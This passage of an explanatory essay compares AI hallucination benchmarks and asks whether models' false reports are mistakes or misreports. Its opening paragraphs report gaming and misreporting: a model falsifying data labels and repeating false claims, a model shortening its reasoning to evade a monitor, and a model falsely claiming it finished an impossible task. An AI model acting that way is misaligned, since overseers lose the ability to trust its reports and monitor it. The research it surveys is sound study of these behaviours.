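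Honest mistakes should sometimes make a model's work look worse than it is. A commenter on *It's really difficult to get AIs to be dishonest or evil* cites the AI Village, a project in which AI agents work together in public, as evidence that models' falsehoods tend to be self-serving. This pattern would suggest that training favoured flattering reports. It would not show that the model knew any particular report was false, because training could also lead it to judge its own work too generously.

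Some tests, such as MASK, establish what a model believes and then measure whether it will contradict its own stated belief when a prompt pushes it to. *Honesty & Hallucinations* gives honesty rates of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3% for Opus 4.6. Comparing a model's answers with its stated beliefs separates lies from ignorance better than comparing them with an answer key. But the pressure comes from the prompt and not from failure at a hard task, so a model could do well on MASK and still describe unfinished work as more complete than it is.

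Researchers can also change what a model expects to happen without changing how hard the task is. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models. OpenAI reports that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and in none of another 20,000 runs where the prompt explained how inaccurate data could harm welfare. At the original rate, we would expect falsified labels in 34 of those 20,000 runs.

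The explanation did not make labelling easier, so the false labels probably did not come from inability. In some follow-up conversations, Astra repeated its false claims or withheld a correction, unlike the models that admitted their failures to Greenblatt. Apollo warns against drawing strong conclusions from the low rate because it had only three days for testing and Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test.

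Telling a model that someone will check its work should affect misreports more than honest mistakes, although it could also make the model more careful. OpenAI found that telling Astra about a monitor that read its reasoning could make it shorten that reasoning disproportionately, which sometimes let it evade the monitor. This shows that Astra can respond to oversight, but it doesn't show whether oversight changes the accuracy of its final reports. A closer test would give a model the same hard tasks with and without notice that a person will rerun its work, then compare how often it fails and how many failures it admits.

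The invented cosine shows that a model misreported what it did, but not whether it represented its account as false. The model's internal activity could provide more direct evidence of whether it did. A blogger's review of Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025) describes a case closer to deliberate deception, in which the model left something out of an answer and appeared to recognise the omission as deceptive. This is one case, and the missing information did not concern a task the model had failed.

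A model may give a false report without recognizing that it failed. When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suppressed Qwen's task-badness signal, it gave false reports, possibly because it no longer registered the failure, in which case the reports would be mistakes. They did not check this, and such a large change could have disrupted other things too.

Training for honesty could also help to separate misreports from mistakes. Anthropic tested honesty methods in settings where models make statements they believe to be false. The most effective methods were prompts that encourage honesty and training on general examples that discourage deception. If such methods removed a false report without making the model better at the task or at checking its work, the report was probably a misreport. False reports that remained would more likely be mistakes. Joglekar and colleagues' earlier result fits this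 division, because their models learned to confess deliberate violations but not hallucinations.

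## Frontier, older and open-weight models compared

If models hallucinate because a task is near their limit, stronger models should hallucinate less on the same questions, since more of them are within reach. The overall false-answer rate does fall as models get stronger. On AA-Omniscience, a factual test from Artificial Analysis, the most accurate model in November 2026 gave about half as many false answers as the most accurate models a year earlier. But the conditional hallucination rate, which is how often a model makes up an answer when it lacks one, shows no such decline. It is about two-thirds for some frontier models and a tenth or less for others.

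### A year of AA-Omniscience scores

In November 2025, Jackson and colleagues reported that only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. By April 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led their leaderboard with a score of 33. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led it in August with 43, and Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on 1 November with 54.

The table shows some of the leading models. Any two of accuracy, net score and conditional rate determine the third, so some of these figures are calculated from rounded scores. Rounding can shift a calculated conditional rate by about four points either way. The DeepLearning.AI article *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding* gives the conditional rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7.

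| Date of results | Model | Right | Wrong | Conditional hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 49% | 5 |
| November 2025 | Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% | 0 |
| November 2025 | GPT-5 | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 20% | 36% | 26 |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 50% | 33 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 86% | 20 |
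| August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 24% | 62% | 37 |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 22% | 63% | 43 |
| November 2026 (v1.1) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 |
| November 2026 (v1.1) | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 11% | 54 |

Among the most accurate models, false answers fell mainly because the models answered more questions correctly. GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly, and Fable 5.1 answered 68%. GPT-5 gave false answers to 81% of the questions it didn't get right. At that rate, Fable 5.1 would have given false answers to 26% of all questions, not much more than its actual 22%.

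The last two rows come from version 1.1 (October 2026), which has fewer easy questions, so net scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. The conditional rate should be less affected, because removing a question that a model gets right lowers its accuracy but leaves its conditional rate unchanged.

Fable 5.1's accuracy and net score both went up from the 67% and 43 that Jackson and colleagues gave it in September on the old version of the test. Removing easy questions should have lowered both, so something else about the test or the model's set-up probably changed too. Artificial Analysis also runs the Fable models with a fallback model (Opus 4.8 for Fable 5), so a second model may have written some of the answers.

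### Accuracy and abstention at the frontier

Out of every 100 questions on the same test, Fable 5.1 got about nine more right than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also about 17 more wrong. Of the questions it answered, Carbon got about 93% right, compared with 76% for Fable 5.1.

Which model is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Fable 5.1 leads 68 to 59 with no penalty, but Carbon leads 54 to 46 with the benchmark's one-point penalty. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future edition might subtract only half a point, which would put the two almost level, at 57 for Fable 5.1 and 56 for Carbon.

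Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest conditional rate in November 2026, at 4%. Its net score was outside the top three, so no higher than Fable 5.1's 46. Since it gave so few false answers, Argon got at most about 49% of the questions right. It may have stored fewer of the tested facts than Carbon, or it may have declined more questions that it could have answered correctly.

Yona and colleagues argue that a model usually loses many right answers when its errors are reduced this far. Carbon's accuracy is only nine points below the highest, so if it did lose many right answers, it must have started with a great deal of knowledge. Testing Carbon with an instruction to guess, as Kalai and colleagues did with GPT-5-mini, would show how many right answers it withholds.

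The developers' models have moved in different directions:

- **Google:** Gemini 3 Pro Preview had a conditional rate of 88%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was about as accurate, but its rate was 50%, and the share of all questions it got wrong fell from about 40% to 22%.
- **xAI:** Grok 4 had a rate of 64% in November 2025. By April 2026, a version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate on the leaderboard, at 17%.
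- **Anthropic:** The rate was 36% for Opus 4.7 and 62% for Opus 5. It was probably lower again for Opus 5.5, whose scores in November imply a rate of at most about 53%.
- **OpenAI:** The rate was above 80% for both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 in September, but its accuracy was not among the top three, which implies a rate of at most about 60%.

The two Gemini 3 models come closest to a controlled comparison, because they had similar accuracy but guessed at very different rates. The two Claude models show that a gain in knowledge doesn't always reduce false answers. Out of every 100 questions, Opus 5 got about 15 more right than Opus 4.7, but also about four more wrong. More guessing alone can't explain the gain in accuracy, since guesses on questions a model would otherwise decline are seldom right that often. Opus 5 apparently knew more and was also more willing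 to answer when it didn't know.

These changes fit the view that training largely determines how often a model guesses. Leaderboards may now also be pushing developers towards abstention. When Artificial Analysis revised its Intelligence Index, a widely followed ranking of general ability, it dropped three older tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding and added AA-Omniscience, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. AA-Omniscience remains one of the index's nine tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Kalai and colleagues had complained that well-known leaderboards provided no incentive to abstain. The index now does, but Anthropic's rate rose over the same period, which suggests that the incentive is weak or that developers respond to it differently.

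A newer model can also misreport its work more often than an older one. According to the DeepLearning.AI article on GPT-5.5, Apollo Research found that the model falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. Since neither model could have completed the task, the increase doesn't reflect a difference in ability.

### How a tiny model reached 1%

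MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, had the lowest conditional rate on the August leaderboard, at 1%. A model this small can store few of the facts in the test. It must have declined nearly every question it couldn't answer correctly.

A model that gets 2 of 100 questions right and 1 wrong, and declines the other 97, has a conditional rate of 1 in 98, or about 1%, and a net score of 1. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. A low conditional rate can mean that a model declines mainly the questions it would get wrong or that it declines almost everything, so the rate means little without the model's accuracy.

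Jackson and colleagues foresaw this problem, but it hardly arose in November 2025. Among their 36 models, the lowest share of questions attempted was 42%, and the next lowest was 65%.

MiniCPM5-1B doesn't contradict Guo and Li's theory that limited storage leads to invention, because declining everything requires no memory of which facts are which.

### Larger models within a family

The HalluHard benchmark allows a comparison of models from the same developer. The table gives the hallucination rates that Fan and colleagues reported in early 2026. Each rate is the share of claims that are hallucinated, except in the coding column, where it is the share of responses that contain a hallucination.

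| Model | Weights | Legal cases | Research | Medical guidelines | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | Closed | 77% | 97% | 95% | 71% | 85% |
| GPT-5-mini | Closed | 64% | 93% | 93% | 55% | 76% |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 53% | 91% | 93% | 50% | 72% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | Closed | 47% | 87% | 84% | 41% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | 46% | 79% | 73% | 37% | 59% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | Closed | 34% | 75% | 74% | 32% | 54% |
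| GPT-5.2, with reasoning and search | Closed | 36% | 53% | 49% | 16% | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | 67% | 93% | 96% | 63% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 52% | 87% | 86% | 37% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 45% | 84% | 86% | 26% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | Closed | 33% | 30% | 29% | 29% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Closed | 52% | 89% | 89% | 48% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 46% | 84% | 86% | 32% | 62% |
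| DeepSeek-Chat (V3.2) | Open | 56% | 90% | 89% | 68% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner (V3.2) | Open | 56% | 89% | 88% | 75% | 77% |
| Kimi K2, with reasoning | Open | 70% | 94% | 95% | 62% | 80% |
| GLM-4.7, with reasoning | Open | 68% | 91% | 91% | 59% | 77% |

Average hallucination rates fell from the smallest to the largest model in both the GPT-5 and Claude families. The drops were largest in coding and law. In research and medicine, most models without search had rates above 80%, so there was less room to see a difference. On medical guidelines, GPT-5 did no better than GPT-5-mini.

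The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their models' parameter counts and models in the same family can differ in training too. The rates also don't show whether larger models abstained more. According to Fan and colleagues, a 2025 study by Ravichander and colleagues found that larger models generally hallucinated less when a task required an answer, but not necessarily when the right response was to refuse. That fits the AA-Omniscience results, in which the most accurate models were often not the ones that abstained most.

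More recent models did better too. GPT-5.2's average rate was 13 points lower than GPT-5's, and turning on reasoning lowered both rates. The gain from reasoning depended on the model. On legal cases, GPT-5.2's rate was 46% without reasoning, 29% with low effort, 34% with medium and 26% with high. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed between 45% and 46% at every level of effort, though it cited about 730 distinct sources at low effort and 1,070 at high. Fan and colleagues point out that longer answers with more claims and references give a model more chances to make a mistake.

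Web search lowered average hallucination rates more than moving to a new model generation did. It cut the rate by 30 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and by about 16 points for GPT-5.2 with reasoning. But with search, Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on coding, and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal cases.

### How open-weight models compare

The open-weight models in HalluHard had average hallucination rates of 76% to 80%, well above the 54% to 62% of the best closed models without search. However, their rates were close to those of GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the gap is mainly with the largest closed models.

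The gap also depends on the subject. In research and medicine, both DeepSeek models did slightly better than GPT-5 without reasoning. Much of the DeepSeek models' poor average comes from coding, where DeepSeek-Reasoner hallucinated in 75% of responses, compared with 41% for GPT-5 with reasoning.

Reasoning made no clear difference to the two DeepSeek models, and Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that open-weight models still reason less effectively. That may be true of DeepSeek, but the other two open-weight models ran only with reasoning, so their results can't show whether reasoning helped.

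Search widens the practical gap. Fan and colleagues tested search only with GPT and Claude models, because the open-weight models' own interfaces did not support it. The gap between Opus 4.5 with search (30%) and GLM-4.7 without it (77%) therefore reflects a difference in tools as well as models. Someone who runs an open-weight model can connect it to a search engine, but HalluHard doesn't measure how much that would help.

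Releasing a model's weights doesn't change how it answers. Open-weight and closed models differ because of their size, data and training, and their results on AA-Omniscience overlap. Jackson and colleagues found in 2025 that Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from 2024, had low accuracy but also a low hallucination rate. It had a better net score than Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok 4 Fast, which were newer and stronger on general tests. The open-weight models MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b also did well on general tests but often guessed on AA-Omniscience.

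### One model with two very different rates

A model that looks cautious on AA-Omniscience can look unreliable on HalluHard. In 2025, Claude Haiku 4.5 had one of the lowest conditional hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience, at 26%, while GPT-5's was 81%. On HalluHard, Haiku 4.5 had a hallucination rate of 80%, and GPT-5's was lower with or without reasoning.

Much of this reversal comes from differences in what the tests count. Haiku 4.5 got 16% of the AA-Omniscience questions right and about 22% wrong, while GPT-5 got 39% right and about 49% wrong.

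| Measure on AA-Omniscience | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 22% | 49% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions it did not get right | 26% | 81% |
| Wrong answers as a share of its right and wrong answers | 58% | 56% |

HalluHard's rate is closest to the last row, because it is the share of a model's claims that are unsupported. Even on AA-Omniscience, where Haiku 4.5 abstained far more often than GPT-5, the two models were wrong about equally often when they answered.

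The two tests also give models different opportunities to abstain. In AA-Omniscience, models are asked for a short answer and told that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. In HalluHard, they are asked for a detailed answer with sources, and the grader samples up to five claims from each reply, so a model gains little by leaving out one doubtful detail. Fan and colleagues found that models abstained much more often on their short questions than in long answers. HalluHard also checks a model's sources, which AA-Omniscience doesn't require.

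GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, may show the same split. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 had a conditional rate of 28% on AA-Omniscience, while its predecessor GLM-4.7 had a rate of 77% on HalluHard. Some of the difference could be a real improvement between the two models. But a low rate on short questions may only mean that a model readily declines to answer, so it is not good evidence that the model's long answers are well supported.

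### Parameter count and guessing

Among open-weight models, whose sizes are public, Jackson and colleagues found that larger ones were clearly more accurate, which fits Li's finding that recall grows with the number of parameters. But the larger models did not consistently have lower hallucination rates, and size predicted the net score poorly. Two Nvidia models, with 9 billion and 49 billion parameters, had better net scores than other models of similar or greater size.

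Among open-weight models, MiniCPM5-1B has the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, has the highest, at 94%, according to arrowtsx.dev. Closed models have ranged almost as widely, from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 88% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

The figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 are second-hand and less certain than those in the AA-Omniscience table above. The blog's figure of 86% for GPT-5.5 matches the leaderboard's, but its figure for Fable 5 is 48%, while the leaderboard's scores from August imply about 63%. These Fable 5 figures may refer to different settings of the model.

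The blog argues that very large models hallucinate more because training on huge amounts of factual text teaches them to always have an answer. It supports this with a programming request that contained a contradiction. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote about 7,700 tokens of reasoning and then produced code as if the request made sense, while GLM-5.2 wrote about 800 and pointed out the contradiction. The evidence is a single prompt, and the two models differ in much more than size.

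A commenter on Hacker News reported that DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest hallucination rate of all, even though it has less than half as many parameters as GLM-5.2. This is a good reason to doubt that size is the cause. If the report is correct, the smaller and larger DeepSeek models both guess heavily, while GLM-5.2, which is between them in size, does not. That suggests that DeepSeek's training methods are responsible. It also agrees with Kazei's finding that small models of similar accuracy can differ greatly in how often they refuse, probably because of post-training.

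Size therefore seems to affect mainly how often a model lacks the answer. At the same conditional rate, a larger model gives fewer false answers because it knows more, but frequent guessing can cancel this advantage. For example, a small model that answers 15% of questions correctly and has a conditional rate of 25% gives false answers to 21% of all questions, while a large model that answers 45% correctly and has a conditional rate of 90% gives false answers to 50%.

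### Tests chosen to be hard

Comparisons between generations can mislead because researchers usually design a benchmark to be hard for the models available at the time. Jackson and colleagues tested each candidate question on models from several developers and used the results to ensure that the final set was difficult. This puts those models at a disadvantage.

Suppose an older and a newer model each know 500 of 1,000 facts, and the facts they know overlap only by chance. If a benchmark's designers keep only the 500 questions that the older model gets wrong, the older model scores 0% and the newer one about 50%, so the newer model appears to know far more even though both know the same amount. The bias should be smaller in practice because real filters are less extreme and models tend to know many of the same facts. Even so, some of the rise in AA-Omniscience accuracy since November 2025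 may come from this bias rather than from greater knowledge.

Comparing scores from different benchmarks is riskier still. Fan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-5 family hallucinated at rates as low as about 1% without web search on LongFact, an older test of long factual answers. On HalluHard, also without search, GPT-5's rate averaged 72%, or 65% with reasoning. LongFact, unlike HalluHard, covers well-documented subjects and requires no citations. Because of these differences, comparing an older model's LongFact score with GPT-5's HalluHard score could wrongly suggest that hallucination had become much worse.

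Older tests also no longer separate the best models. With web search, GPT-5 scored 95.1% on SimpleQA, where about 3% of the reference answers are probably wrong, so it had almost no room to improve. Vectara, a company that runs a hallucination leaderboard, replaced its dataset with a harder one after the leading models bunched together at the top. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that models now get near-top scores within months on tests that researchers meant to stay difficult for years.

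Each time a new benchmark replaces an old one, the newest models look worse than they did on the old one. This may help explain why published hallucination rates often seem to stay high while models improve. A benchmark that keeps the same questions for too long can make hallucination seem almost solved, because few of its questions are still near the models' limit.

Jackson and colleagues used GPT-5 to write and filter the questions in their fixed test, and they acknowledge that the wording may favour models from the same family. Rankings varied by subject. In 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science.

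Two other possible distortions appear to be small. The questions favour recent facts, which could help models with newer training data, but fewer than 2% of the original questions depended on information that first became available in 2025. Developers could also have trained later models on the 10% of the original questions that Jackson and colleagues made public. But when Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' net scores on the public and private questions in October 2026, it found a correlation of 0.991 and an average difference of 0.2 points.
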